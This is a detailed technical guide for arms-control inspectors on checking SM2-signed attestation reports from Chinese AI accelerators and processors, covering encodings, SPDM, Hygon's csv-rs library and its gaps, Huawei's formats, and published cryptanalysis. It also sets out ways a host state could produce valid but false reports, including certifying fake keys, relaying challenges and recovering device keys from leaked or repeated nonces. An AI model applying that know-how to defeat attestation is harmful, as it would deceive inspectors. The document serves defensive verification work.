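An inspector doesn't need SM2 support in the kernel, because an ordinary program can check a chip's report. The kernel needs SM2 if the machine itself has to check signatures, for instance on files. The proposed code in Gu's third patch, *crypto/sm2: Rework sm2 alg with sig_alg backend* (2025), would not suit SPDM as it stands, because it has the default user ID built in and takes signatures in a different encoding.

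The episode still shows that widely used Western software can drop support for SM2 for reasons unrelated to its security. An inspectorate that relied on that support would have to maintain its own copy of the code. Chinese distributions such as openEuler may well carry code that the main kernel lacks.

### Signature and key encodings

A signature is a pair of numbers, but a chip sends bytes, and there are two common ways to turn one into the other.

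The raw form is r followed by s, 32 bytes each, so it is always 64 bytes long. SPDM uses this form. Certificates use ASN.1, a general notation for structured data, which wraps each number in a tag and a length. ASN.1 treats a number whose first bit is 1 as negative, so the encoder has to put a zero byte in front of r or s if its first bit is 1, and the signature's length varies. One of the two test signatures in the kernel code is 71 bytes long because s needed the extra byte.

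The other test signature, which is 70 bytes long, breaks the rule. Its r begins with the byte d9, whose first bit is 1, but has no zero byte in front. The kernel code reads r as a positive number anyway, while a strict ASN.1 parser would treat it as negative and reject the signature. An inspector's program should be able to report this as an encoding error, since the signature may still be mathematically valid.

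To pass an SPDM signature to software that expects ASN.1, the inspector splits the 64 bytes into two 32-byte numbers, removes unnecessary leading zeros from each, puts a zero byte in front of any number whose first bit is 1, and attaches the tags and lengths.

In SPDM, SM2 and ECDSA signatures both put r before s, with the most significant byte of each number first. Many processors store integers in memory with the least significant byte first, so firmware that copied the numbers out without converting them would send each number's bytes in reverse order.

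The standard uncompressed SM2 public key is 65 bytes long and consists of the byte 04 followed by the x-coordinate and the y-coordinate. According to gmsm, some implementations leave out the 04 and send only 64 bytes, which no Chinese standard for SM2 permits. The kernel code would reject both this 64-byte key and the compressed form, which contains only the x-coordinate and a sign.

#### Object identifiers

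Certificates identify their algorithms with object identifiers, which are registered strings of numbers such as 1.2.156.10197.1.401. A certificate may list SM2 as the key's algorithm, or it may list the general identifier for elliptic-curve keys and specify SM2 only as the curve. The deleted kernel code accepted both. A program that supports only the general identifier might treat the key as an ECDSA key on an unfamiliar curve and check the signature with the wrong equations.

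Chinese standards do not always use identifiers consistently, even within one document. According to the gmsm guide, the appendices of GM/T 0091-2020, which covers deriving keys from passwords, give two identifiers for the same SM3-based function, and an example in the standard uses a third. The guide recommends 1.2.156.10197.1.401.2, the one in common use, and warns that products claiming to follow the standard may not work together. An inspector is unlikely to encounter this problem when checking a report, because public keys do not need password protection. It could matter to a laboratory that exchanges encrypted private keys with a Chinese partner for testing.

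The standards also changed the order of the parts in an SM2 ciphertext between 2010 and 2012, but this does not affect signatures.

### SM2 in SPDM, TPM and TLS

A chip sends its signature inside some protocol, and the protocol determines what M contains.

#### SPDM

SPDM is the closest match to the inspector's exchange, because it covers both the identity of a device and the measurements of its firmware. The two sides first agree on a version and a set of algorithms. The device then signs a hash of the transcript, which contains the relevant messages in the order the two sides exchanged them. The inspector therefore needs all those messages from the data centre, not just the final report. If a message was sent twice, the transcript includes only one copy.

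For a chip that has agreed to use SM2 and SM3, DMTF's rules lead to these steps:

1. Hash the transcript with SM3, which gives 32 bytes.
2. Build a prefix of exactly 100 bytes. It starts with the text "dmtf-spdm-v1.3.*" four times over, if the version is 1.3. After this come one or more zero bytes and a label, which begins with "responder-" when the device is the signer and goes on to describe the purpose of the signature.
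3. Join the prefix and the hash to form M, which is 132 bytes long.
4. Compute Z with an empty user ID. The two length bytes are then both zero, and the input to Z shrinks from 210 bytes to 194.
5. Compute e = SM3(Z ‖ M).
6. Take r from the first 32 bytes of the signature and s from the last 32, and run the check.

SM3 runs three times: on the transcript, on the inputs to Z, and on Z and M together. A verifier who hashed only the report would get the wrong e, even with the right public key. The prefix prevents a signature made for one purpose from passing as one made for another.

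The specification requires both ends to use the hash they have agreed on, which need not be SM3, so a device could in principle combine SM2 with SHA-256. The notes to *libspdm*, DMTF's open-source reference implementation, advise against mixing American and Chinese algorithms. The inspector can read the agreed hash from the negotiation messages.

SPDM is now also an international standard. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) was published in February 2026 as ISO/IEC 25706:2026 and includes clauses on signing and verifying with SM2. Negotiators can cite it instead of an industry association's documents. It contains version 1.3.1 of the protocol, however, and DMTF had already published 1.3.2 in August 2024. The difference should be small, because DMTF's correction releases are supposed to change the format only to fix mistakes or vulnerabilities.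 An agreement would still need to name a version. The signed prefix also includes the version number, but only as far as "1.3".

The specification supports SM2, so a chipmaker who wants to offer SM2 attestation can follow a published format instead of inventing one. A given accelerator may still lack SM2.

#### TPM 2.0

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component that can hold keys and sign measurements of the machine it sits in. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, keeps a registry of algorithms that includes the SM2 curve. SPDM takes its curve parameters from that registry, so SPDM and the TPM share a definition of the curve. A registry entry provides only a name and parameters, so the inspector would have to query each TPM to find out which algorithms it supports.

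China's counterpart to the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module, is designed around Chinese algorithms. The SM2 equations would be the same, but a program written to parse TPM reports would need the module's message format to extract the signed bytes.

#### TLS 1.3

A TLS signature shows who is at the other end of a connection, not what firmware a chip runs, so the inspector needs SM2 for TLS only if the data centre requires it.

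Yang's profile, RFC 8998, applies to TLS 1.3 and no earlier version. It gives SM2 with SM3 the hexadecimal code 0708 and the SM2 curve the number 41. The official registries list both as not recommended. To use the profile, a client must offer the SM2 curve, the SM2 signature scheme and an SM4 cipher. If the client and server have no cipher in common, the server ends the connection, so an ordinary foreign browser or download tool might never receive the report.

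The profile also warns implementers to find out for themselves which user ID a certificate's issuer used. It doesn't require the certificate to state the ID, so the inspector should get it from the manufacturer along with the root public key.

### Running the check with public software

A foreigner can run the whole check with software that anyone can download. No step requires a Chinese licence key, a secret parameter or a connection to a Chinese server.

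The most direct tool for an SPDM report is libspdm, which can use either OpenSSL or Mbed TLS as its cryptographic library. It supports SM2 signatures and SM3 with OpenSSL, but no Chinese algorithms with Mbed TLS. Even with OpenSSL, it lacks SM2 key exchange and SM4 in the mode that SPDM uses for encryption. The inspector could therefore use the OpenSSL version to check a signed report, but not to open an encrypted SPDM session that relied entirely on Chinese algorithms.

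gmsm provides a second route, independent of OpenSSL. It has a mode that accepts a finished hash and skips Z. An inspector can compute Z with the empty ID, hash it together with M, convert the raw signature to ASN.1 and pass both to that mode. This avoids any automatic substitution of the default ID. Two libraries that agree on the same report make a programming error much less likely to go unnoticed.

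Before relying on either, the inspector should test them on known signatures that cover the right steps. The kernel's two test signatures come with the hash already computed, so they test the equations but not the calculation of Z. The signature in the gmsm guide covers Z, but only with the default ID. For the empty ID, DMTF offers an emulator that runs both the inspector's and the device's sides of an SPDM exchange, and a separate tool that decodes recorded traffic. The emulator uses libspdm for both sides, so a mistake in the library could affect both and go unnoticed. It would be sensible to check the emulator's signatures with gmsm too. The kernel code is useful to read but a poor model to copy, because its range test accepts values equal to n.

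Besides public software, the inspector needs the manufacturer's genuine root public key, the user ID used for each certificate, the agreed SPDM version and the complete transcript. A manufacturer may also use a layout that no general tool can read, as the Chinese processor maker Hygon does with its own certificate format. A competent programmer can write a parser if the manufacturer has published the layout. Otherwise, the inspector may be unable to find r, s and P in the data, even with a good SM2 library.

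## Verifying a report from a Chinese accelerator, step by step

Hygon has published enough code for a foreigner to check a report from its DCU accelerator. The code is a library, *csv-rs 0.1.0*, by fangbaoshun, who lists a Hygon email address. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets an inspector read, run and modify it. The library also handles reports from Hygon's server processors.

The library's check can establish that a key certified by Hygon signed the report and that the report contains the right challenge, but not that the accelerator is running approved firmware. The inspector has to check the firmware separately. Later versions of the library may behave differently.

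### The fields of a DCU report

Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* defines a report as seven fields followed by a signature:

| Field | Length in bytes | Position | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | 0–3 | Number of the report format |
| Chip ID | 16 | 4–19 | Identifier of this chip, stored as text |
| User data | 64 | 20–83 | The inspector's challenge |
| Measurement | 32 | 84–115 | Hash that identifies what the chip measured |
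| Reserved | 128 | 116–243 | No documented meaning |
| Signature usage | 4 | 244–247 | Code for the purpose of the signature |
| Signature algorithm | 4 | 248–251 | Code for the algorithm |

These fields total 252 bytes, and the signature covers all of them. The signature adds another 144 bytes, so the complete report is 396 bytes long. The accelerator's driver puts a 32-byte header in front, which gives the report's size and is not part of the signed data.

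A 32-byte measurement could be an SM3 or SHA-256 hash, since both have that length. The field's definition doesn't specify the hash function or the firmware it covers, so the inspector would have to get both from Hygon.

The function that checks the signature calls SM2, although a comment in the code describes the signature as ECDSA and the data structure that holds it is named after ECDSA. An inspector who believed the comment would use the wrong equations and reject every genuine report.

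Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* also lays out the signature differently from SPDM. Each of the two numbers, r and s, has a 72-byte field, although an SM2 number needs only 32 bytes. Hygon stores the least significant byte first, while SPDM stores the most significant byte first. To convert a signature, the inspector takes the first 32 bytes of each field and reverses them. The other 40 bytes should be zero.

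### From challenge to result

The chain has three keys. Hygon calls its root key the HRK. The root key certifies an intermediate key, the Hygon signing key or HSK, and the HSK certifies the device key, which Hygon calls the chip endorsement key or CEK. With the functions in Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/mod.rs*, a check would go like this:

1. The inspector draws 64 random bytes as the challenge and sends them to the data centre.
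2. A program on the data centre's machine searches for DCUs and passes the same 64 bytes to each one through the driver. Each DCU returns a signed report, and the data centre sends the reports to the inspector.
3. The inspector's program reads the chip ID in a report and fetches the certificates for the HSK and that chip's CEK. It tries a local folder first and then Hygon's server.
4. The program compares all 64 bytes of the challenge with the user data in the report.
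5. It checks four signatures in turn: the HRK's signature on its own certificate, the HRK's on the HSK certificate, the HSK's on the CEK certificate, and the CEK's on the report.
6. It moves on to the next report, or stops with an error at the first failure.

The program compares the challenge before it checks any signature. This is safe because a report has to pass both tests, but a forged report with an old challenge will appear to be merely out of date.

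A programmer should follow the code rather than the comments above the verification function, which are wrong in two places. The comments give the length of the challenge as 16 bytes, but the function requires 64. They also describe the certificates as DER, the encoding used for ordinary web certificates, but the function reads Hygon's own format.

The first of the four signatures provides almost no evidence, because anyone can create a key and use it to sign its own certificate. The inspector's trust in the chain comes from the copy of the root certificate inside the library. A comment in Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* lists Hygon's certificate server as the source of that copy. Someone who tampered with the library could replace the file and make a false chain pass. The inspector should therefore compare it with a root certificate obtained by another route, ideally one that the manufacturer handed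 over when the agreement was signed. This comparison does not establish who controls the matching private key.

#### Getting the certificates

The DCU's report doesn't contain any certificates, so the inspector cannot finish the check from the report alone. The library can download them, but only if the programmer switches on that optional feature. Without it, the inspector can still pass certificates to the function that verifies a single report.

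An inspectorate may prefer to keep local copies of the certificates. Hygon can see from each download which chip is being checked and when, and an inspection that depends on Hygon's server fails if the server is down or refuses foreign connections. The library's function for saving certificates writes the HSK and CEK to separate files, but its function for loading them looks for one combined file with a different name. If an inspector saves the certificates with the first function, the second won't find them and will contact the server anyway. Joining the two files, HSK first, and giving the result the name that the loading function expects solves this.

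### Hygon's certificates

Hygon's certificates are fixed blocks of bytes rather than X.509 certificates, which secure websites use. A program finds each field by its position, and the published code is enough to write a parser.

The certificates have two layouts. The HRK and HSK certificates in Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/ca/cert/mod.rs* have a single signature. Each contains the key's ID, the signing key's ID, a code for the key's purpose, the public key and the SM2 user ID. Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* defines the public key as a curve code followed by the two coordinates, each in a 72-byte field.

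The CEK certificate has two signature slots, each with a code for the signer's purpose, a code for the algorithm and space for a signature. Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/csv/cert/mod.rs* tries the HSK's public key on each slot and accepts the certificate as soon as one signature verifies, so the other slot may hold an invalid signature. The signatures don't cover the slots themselves, so anyone who handles the file can change an unused slot without affecting the result.

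Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/mod.rs* defines algorithm codes only for SM2 signatures, SM2 key exchange and "none". The library treats a slot with any other code as empty, so it would ignore an ECDSA signature in the second slot without raising an error, which matters for a dual-algorithm scheme. Hygon's list of key purposes includes an owner's certificate authority, so the second slot may be meant for the machine owner's signature.

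Hygon's *csv_rs/crypto/mod.rs* compares a key's purpose code with the one expected for the signature and rejects a mismatch before doing any arithmetic. So only a root key can sign an HSK certificate, and only a CEK can sign a DCU report. Somebody who stole the HSK could use it to certify false device keys, but not to create further signing keys.

An X.509 certificate includes the dates between which it is valid. Hygon's certificates have no named field for a date, and the library does not check for one, so a chip's age does not affect whether the library accepts its certificate.

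### Repeating the check without Hygon's library

It would be odd for an inspectorate to rely only on a program written by the company whose chips it is inspecting. A second check with other software needs the following steps:

1. Take the first 252 bytes of the report as the message M.
2. Read the user ID from the CEK certificate, using only as many bytes as its length field gives.
3. Take the two coordinates of the public key from the same certificate.
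4. Compute Z, and then e = SM3(Z ‖ M).
5. Convert r and s to the usual byte order and run the SM2 equations.

The user ID is easier to find than in TLS or SPDM because the certificate contains it. Hygon's default for a CEK is HYGON-SSD-CEK, which has 13 characters, so the input to Z would be 207 bytes long. The defaults for the HSK and HRK end in HSK and HRK respectively. The inspector needs the ID of the HSK that signed the CEK certificate to check that certificate, and the ID of the HRK to check the HSK certificate.

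If the byte order of the coordinates is unclear, the inspector can test whether the point lies on the SM2 curve. Coordinates read in the wrong byte order will almost certainly fail the test.

A DCU report has no message transcript and no 100-byte prefix, so a tool made for SPDM, such as libspdm, will not accept it. General SM2 software can verify it if the programmer sets the user ID explicitly. According to OpenSSL's *EVP PKEY SM2*, the library's default ID was empty until version 4.0, when it became 1234567812345678. Neither default is right for a Hygon report. A program that left the ID unset could also verify SPDM signatures correctly for years and then reject all of them after an upgrade to version 4.0.

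### What the inspector still has to check

#### The measurement

Hygon's verification function takes the report, the expected challenge and the certificates as inputs, but not an approved measurement. Suppose an operator installs modified firmware, and the DCU measures it correctly and signs the result. The function returns success because the signature is valid and the challenge matches, even though the report contains evidence of the change.

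The missing comparison would take one line of code, but the list of approved values is much harder to produce. Hygon could supply the hashes, but a foreign government would probably want to see the firmware too.

#### Revoked keys

A manufacturer that learns of a stolen device key would normally revoke it by publishing a notice that the key should no longer be trusted. The verification code does not check for such a notice. It also does not check whether Hygon has revoked an HSK, which would affect every chip that the HSK certified. The negotiators would need to agree on who keeps the list of revoked keys and how quickly it reaches the inspectors.

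#### The number of accelerators

The function that collects reports returns an error if it receives none, but if only some of the DCUs respond, it can return a shorter list without warning. The function that verifies a list on the inspector's side does not count the reports or check that their chip IDs are different.

A data centre with eight DCUs could therefore send only seven reports, or the same report eight times, and the library would accept either. It would also accept an empty list, because no check would fail. An inspector needs an inventory of chip IDs and should compare it with the reports by hand or with a short program.

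#### The identity of the chip

The library uses the chip ID to look up a certificate but never compares the ID with anything inside the certificate. If the inspector downloads the certificate from Hygon, Hygon's server links the ID to the key. If the data centre supplies the certificate, that link depends on the firmware having put the right ID in the report.

Hygon's server processors and DCUs use the same root certificate, and their device keys have the same purpose code. No named field in the CEK certificate identifies the product, so the certificate alone might not show whether a key belongs to a DCU or a processor. Hygon could settle this by providing a list of the chip IDs assigned to DCUs.

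The verification code also ignores the report's version, signature usage and signature algorithm. These are worth comparing with the expected values, because the signature covers them and an unexpected value could indicate different firmware or a new report format.

### Hygon's CPU report

An inspector may also want a report from the server's main processor, because it executes part of the software that controls a training run. Hygon's processors can attest to virtual machines, which are isolated software computers that share one physical machine. The report is much larger than the DCU's, and Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* pads it to 4,096 bytes.

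| | DCU report | CPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 396 bytes | 4,096 bytes with padding |
| Room for a challenge | 64 bytes | 64 bytes, plus a separate random value of 16 bytes |
| Measurement | 32 bytes | 32 bytes, for the virtual machine as it started |
| Certificates inside | None | One, of 2,084 bytes |
| Keys | HRK, HSK, CEK | HRK, HSK, CEK, PEK |

The extra key is the platform endorsement key (PEK). In the processor, the CEK certifies the PEK, and the PEK signs the report. The test code in Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* takes the PEK certificate from the report and downloads the other two certificates from Hygon's server, so the inspector still depends on the manufacturer.

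Both kinds of report use SM2 with SM3. The CPU report also uses SM3 for a keyed hash that protects the PEK certificate and the serial number on their way to the verifier.

There are two versions of the CPU report. In the older one, the firmware disguises most of the fields by combining them with a random four-byte value, which it includes in the report. A program has to undo this before it compares the challenge, or it will reject a genuine report as stale. The older version's signature doesn't cover the usage and algorithm fields. The newer version, which came with version 1.4 of the firmware interface, leaves the fields undisguised, and its signature covers all of them. It also adds registers for further measurements.

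There is some evidence that companies use Hygon's CPU attestation. CNCF (2025), the foundation behind many open-source cloud tools, published a developers' account of their system, which runs in production on Hygon processors and builds on Trustee, an open-source framework for checking attestations. The account is about the CPU, so it is not evidence that data centres have switched on attestation in their DCUs.

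### Huawei's chips and cloud

Huawei makes Kunpeng server processors and Ascend AI accelerators, and its cloud business sells isolated virtual machines called QingTian Enclaves. The public documents clearly identify the signature algorithm only for QingTian.

#### QingTian

QingTian uses ECDSA. The example in Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification*, updated in December 2025, gives the algorithm code −35, which stands for ECDSA with SHA-384. The measurements also use SHA-384, according to Huawei Cloud's *Attestation Document*. Neither guide mentions an SM2 alternative. This fits the evidence from Alibaba Cloud that Chinese rules do not require SM2 for every attestation.

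Huawei's format is closer than Hygon's to what Western software expects. Huawei encodes the document in CBOR, a compact data format, and signs it with COSE, a standard way of signing such data. The document includes a chain of certificates with the root first, but some tools need the opposite order. The inspector can download the root certificate separately and should start from that copy, because a forger could put any root in the document.

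The challenge field is optional. A document without a challenge still has a timestamp, but the inspector would have to trust the clock that produced it, so an agreement should make the challenge compulsory.

QingTian's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, produces the document, and Huawei Cloud's certificate system signs it. The document is therefore a cloud provider's statement about an enclave, which is weaker evidence for an arms inspector than a statement that an accelerator signs with its own device key.

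#### Kunpeng

Huawei's guides to Kunpeng's attestation don't name the signature algorithm. Kunpeng's *Obtaining the Remote Attestation Report* specifies a random 64-byte challenge and offers SHA-256 or SHA-512, but not SM3, for measuring a virtual machine. Kunpeng's *Deploying the Remote Attestation SDK* tells the verifier to install a general COSE library on top of OpenSSL. This weakly suggests an international signature algorithm such as ECDSA, so an inspector should ask Huawei or read the algorithm code in a real report.

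In Kunpeng's *Remote Attestation*, the verifier compares two measurements with reference values, a step that Hygon's function leaves out. One measurement covers the virtual machine and the other covers the platform underneath it. The user can calculate the virtual machine's reference value from the firmware file and the machine's configuration, using a tool that Huawei supplies. An attestation server provides the platform's reference value and the certificate chain, so the inspector would need to know who runs that server.

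The calculation works only if the configuration is exactly right. The tool defaults to a physical address width of 40 bits, but openEuler 24.03 LTS SP3 extends it to 43. An inspector who relied on the old default after an upgrade would calculate a different measurement and might accuse the operator of changing the software.

The installation guide also suggests switching off the check on the download server's certificate if one library fails to download, which disables the check for every later download too. An inspector should ignore this advice, because with the check off, an attacker on the network could replace the code that the inspector uses to verify reports.

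#### Ascend

The QingTian and Kunpeng guides do not cover Ascend, and we cannot assume that what they describe applies to it. Huawei uses ECDSA in its cloud service, but an accelerator has its own firmware and may have its own keys. It is unclear whether any public Ascend document names a signature algorithm, or whether an Ascend accelerator can sign a report. This is a serious gap for an agreement on AI computing, because Ascend is the Huawei product inspectors would most want to query.

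### How failures show

Error names in Hygon's library can be misleading. A bad signature on a report produces the error "NotFound", which suggests a missing file, while a missing certificate can produce "InvalidInput". The download function does not check whether the server reported an error, so it may pass an error page to the next function as if it were a certificate.

The worst failures produce no error.

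| Failure | How it shows in csv-rs | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong user ID | "NotFound" for the report, the same as for a forged signature. This is more likely in a separate program, because csv-rs reads the ID from the certificate | Recover e from the signature and compare it with the hash under other IDs |
| Stale challenge | "InvalidData", before the program has checked any signature | Compare bytes 20–83 with earlier challenges |
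| Altered report | "NotFound", or "InvalidData" if the change is in the challenge | Ask for a new report with a new challenge |
| Missing certificate | A network error if the server does not answer, a decoding error if its reply is too short, or usually "InvalidInput" if the reply is long enough to decode | Look at the server's reply and its status code |
| Invalid CEK certificate | "InvalidInput", if neither slot has a valid signature | Check each slot separately |
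| Unknown measurement | Success | Compare bytes 84–115 with the list of approved values |
| Revoked device key | Success | Compare the chip ID with a list of revoked keys |
| Missing or repeated accelerator | Success | Compare the chip IDs with the inventory |

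## Judging whether a valid signature proves anything about the chip

A report can pass every check in Hygon's library and still be false. Chipmakers designed attestation for customers who trust the manufacturer and worry about the operator. An arms inspector has to worry about both, because the host state can give orders to the data centre's operator and, if the chip is domestic, to the manufacturer.

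Such a state could produce a valid but false report in five ways. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest for a domestic chip.

| | Method | What the state needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certify a key that sits in no chip | Control over whoever holds the root key or an intermediate key | Any number of imaginary accelerators |
| 2 | Relay the challenge to another chip | A compliant chip for each identity, and a network connection | A true report about the wrong chip |
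| 3 | Learn or steer the secret number k | A flaw in the chip's signing code or random numbers, planted or discovered | The device key of a genuine chip |
| 4 | Extract a device key | Laboratory work on each finished chip | The same, one chip at a time |
| 5 | Break the algorithm | A mathematical discovery, or a curve chosen to be weak | Valid signatures under any key |

With American accelerators the order would change. Beijing does not control Nvidia's root key, so relaying the challenge would probably be easiest.

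Breaking the algorithm comes last, but it is probably the first thing a foreign government would suspect about SM2.

### Published attacks on SM3 and SM4

Cryptographers test a hash function by attacking weakened versions of it. SM3 scrambles each block of input in 64 steps. An attack on a 20-step version does not break the full function, but it shows how many steps known techniques can defeat.

To run altered firmware under a measurement that somebody else's firmware produced, a state would have to find a new input with a given hash. For a 256-bit hash, this takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force. A state that writes both versions of the firmware would only need a collision, which is any pair of inputs with the same hash, and finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. It could then submit the harmless version for approval and run the other one with the same measurement.

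| Furthest attack | SM3 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 20 of 64 steps (2013) | 38 of 64 steps (2026) |
| Preimage (an input that produces a given hash) | 32 of 64 steps (2018) | 47 of 64 steps (2026) |

*Finding Collisions for Round-Reduced SM3* (Mendel, Nad and Schläffer, 2013) reports the SM3 collision, though later work may have gone further. A cluster of 72 machines took less than an hour to find a suitable pattern of differences, then a few seconds to find the colliding messages. The attack reached 24 steps when the researchers also chose the hash's starting values, which a real attacker cannot do because SM3 fixes them.

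The preimage attack is from Zou and Dong's *Improved preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on SM3 hash function* (2018). The previous best covered 30 steps and took about 2²⁴⁹ operations, only slightly better than guessing. *Improved boomerang attacks on SM3*, by Bai, Yu and colleagues, reaches 37 steps with a distinguisher, a test that can tell part of the function apart from a random one but does not produce a false measurement.

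Attacks on SHA-256 reach more steps. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 38-step collision would take about 2¹⁰⁴ operations, far beyond any computer, and a 36-step collision about 2⁵⁸, which is feasible. The preimage result is from *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The attacks in the table do not show that SM3 is the stronger hash. Mendel and colleagues pointed out that few people had analysed SM3, while SHA-256 has attracted constant attention. The two designs are similar, and the 2013 attack adapted a method that had worked on SHA-256. Both still have a wide margin against every attack in the table, so an inspector has no published reason to accept SHA-256 measurements and refuse SM3 ones.

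SM4 encrypts data in 32 rounds. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *New Linear Cryptanalysis of Chinese Commercial Block Cipher*, recovered the key from a 24-round version. Li and Sun (2025) described a 23-round attack that needs less time and memory than earlier ones, but slightly more data. Breaking SM4 could expose encrypted logs but would not help anyone forge a report.

### Whether China chose a weak curve for SM2

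No practical attack on correctly implemented SM2 signatures appears to be public. *Security of the SM2 Signature Scheme Against Generalized Key Substitution Attacks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) proves that an attacker who can request signatures on any messages still cannot forge one on a new message. The proof assumes a well-behaved hash function and the "generic group model", in which the attacker can add points but cannot exploit how a particular curve represents them. ECDSA has a similar proof.

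The proof therefore supports the SM2 equations but does not show that the curve is secure. If the people who chose the curve knew a fast way to compute d from dG on it, they could work out any SM2 chip's device key from its public key and use it to make mathematically valid signatures.

China has not explained how it chose the 256-bit curve recommended in the SM2 standard. The standard does not say how this curve was generated or what security conditions it had to meet, according to DiSSECT's *OSCAA SM2*, a page in a public database of standard curves. Code of China's *GB/T 32918.1-2016* (2016) lists an annex on generating curve coefficients quasi-randomly and verifying the result, but that is not evidence that anyone used this method for the recommended curve. An outsider would need the original seed to check.

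*DiSSECT*, the paper by Sedlacek, Suchanek and colleagues that introduced the database, lists SM2 among curves with unknown or ambiguous origins. The group also includes several Russian curves and one that the French cybersecurity agency recommended in 2011.

Outsiders can still test the curve for every weakness they know about. The main tests are:

- The prime p and the largest prime factor of the number of points should both be around 256 bits long.
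- The number of points should not equal p, because a known attack then solves the curve quickly.
- The embedding degree should be large. A small one lets an attacker move the problem into ordinary modular arithmetic, where it is easier.
- A further number, the discriminant, should not be too small, although a small one only speeds up attacks by a limited amount.

These tests cannot find a weakness that only the designer knows. Sedlacek and colleagues looked for statistical oddities that might indicate a hidden weakness, comparing 22 properties of standard curves with those of more than 250,000 simulated ones. The oddities they list among their main findings concern the Russian curves and a curve called BLS12-381, not SM2. Their method is also weaker for SM2 than for some other standards. When the procedure for generating a standard curve is published, they could rerun it thousands of times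 and check whether the official curve stood out. SM2's procedure is unexplained, so they could compare its curve only with random ones.

#### The NIST curves

ECDSA commonly uses curves published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and their origin is also not fully explained. Each curve's coefficients come from hashing a published seed. China has disclosed less about how it chose its own curve. The NIST seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and nobody outside it can say how it made them. Jerry Solinas, who picked them, died in 2023. Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, repeats a rumour that they are hashes of English sentences and offers $12,288 to anyone who can find the sentences.

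Some standards call a curve "verifiably random" if it was generated from a published seed. BADA55, a research project on sabotaged curve standards, calls the term deceptive because anyone can verify that the seed produces the curve, but not that the designer tried only one seed. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the designer could recognise, the designer could try seeds until one produced a weak curve and then publish that seed.

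The computation required is modest. Sedlacek and colleagues generated about 120,000 acceptable curves in at most a week on a 40-core cluster, using a procedure based on the one for the NIST curves. At that rate, a million curves would take about two months, or somewhat longer if all were 256 bits long. The NSA had more computers in the 1990s, though they were slower.

The seeds restrict the NSA a little, because it could search for a weak curve only by trial and error, which would work only if weak curves were fairly common. The designers of SM2 published no seed and could have picked the coefficients of a weak curve directly, even if such curves were extremely rare. The NIST curves are therefore somewhat more transparent than SM2 and considerably less transparent than curves such as Curve25519, whose designer derived it from stated rules that left few choices. Nobody has published a weakness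 in either the NIST curves or the SM2 curve.

The Chinese government also has a reason not to sabotage SM2. According to DiSSECT, the government authorises SM2 for all levels of encryption, including those that protect state secrets. A deliberate weakness would put those secrets at risk if another government found it. An intelligence agency may be confident that nobody else will find the weakness, but a state that can order a company to sign a false certificate has little need to take that chance.

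### How a leaked k gives away the device key

The SM2 check works because k = s + (r + s)d. Anyone who learns the secret number k behind one signature can solve the same equation for the device key:

d = (k − s) / (r + s) mod n

The toy signature from the worked example has r = 1, s = 16, k = 6 and n = 19. Then k − s = −10, and r + s = 17, which is −2 modulo 19. Dividing −10 by −2 gives the device key, d = 5.

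ECDSA has the same weakness, so a negotiator would gain nothing here by asking for it instead of SM2. Its formula rearranges to d = (sk − e)/r. The ECDSA signature with the same inputs was (16, 14), with e = 4, so d = (14 × 6 − 4)/16 = 80/16 = 5.

#### Repeated values of k

A chip can also give away its key by using the same k twice, even if k itself stays secret. Let the toy chip sign a second message, with hash e = 7, and again use k = 6. It gets r = 4 and s = 4. Since k = s + (r + s)d for both signatures, the inspector can set the two expressions equal:

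16 + 17d = 4 + 8d

This simplifies to 9d = −12 modulo 19, so d = 5. The calculation uses only values from the two signatures, which the inspector already has.

An inspectorate should therefore keep every report and look for signs of a repeated k. In ECDSA, a repeated k gives the same r. In SM2, r usually changes because it also depends on the hash e, but r − e stays the same. In the example, r − e is 1 − 4 for the first signature and 4 − 7 for the second, and both equal 16 modulo 19. A program that compared only the r values would miss the repetition.

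#### Values of k that the state can predict

A competent saboteur at the manufacturer would avoid repeating k, for example by making the chip compute each k from a master secret, the chip ID and a counter. These values would never repeat and would look random to outsiders, but anyone with the master secret could compute k for a single report and use it to compute the device key.

No test of the signatures would reveal the faulty design. It is more useful to the state than a false certificate in one respect, because it gives the state the key of a real accelerator that the inspector may have seen and registered. But the state has to get the design into the chip before the factory makes it, and engineers at the manufacturer might notice it.

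### Flaws in SM2 software

A state may not need to plant a flaw, because programmers introduce flaws by accident. On 30 September 2025, OpenSSL's developers disclosed a timing leak in their SM2 code on 64-bit ARM processors. Signing time depended slightly on secret values, so an attacker who measured it could potentially recover the private key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9231* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, says that the person who reported the flaw measured a timing signal that might allow key recovery over a network, but did not try to recover a key that way.

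Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231* rates the flaw "Moderate", partly because an attacker would need very precise timing measurements and a specialised set-up. This is less reassuring for arms control, where the host owns the machine, can put instruments next to it and can ask it for as many signatures as it likes. The attack may therefore be routine for the host's engineers, even if it is awkward for a criminal on the internet.

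The flaw does not endanger an inspector who uses OpenSSL only to check reports, because checking involves no secrets. It would matter if a chip or security module signed reports with the vulnerable code. ARM cores are common in such components. For example, AMD's attestation relies on one as a secure co-processor (Ménétrey et al.). It is unclear whether any Chinese accelerator signs with OpenSSL's code.

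According to OpenCVE's *Timing side-channel in SM2 algorithm on 64 bit ARM* (2025), the flaw did not affect the OpenSSL modules built for US federal certification, which leave out SM2 because it is not an approved algorithm. American certification laboratories therefore have little reason to look for mistakes in SM2 code.

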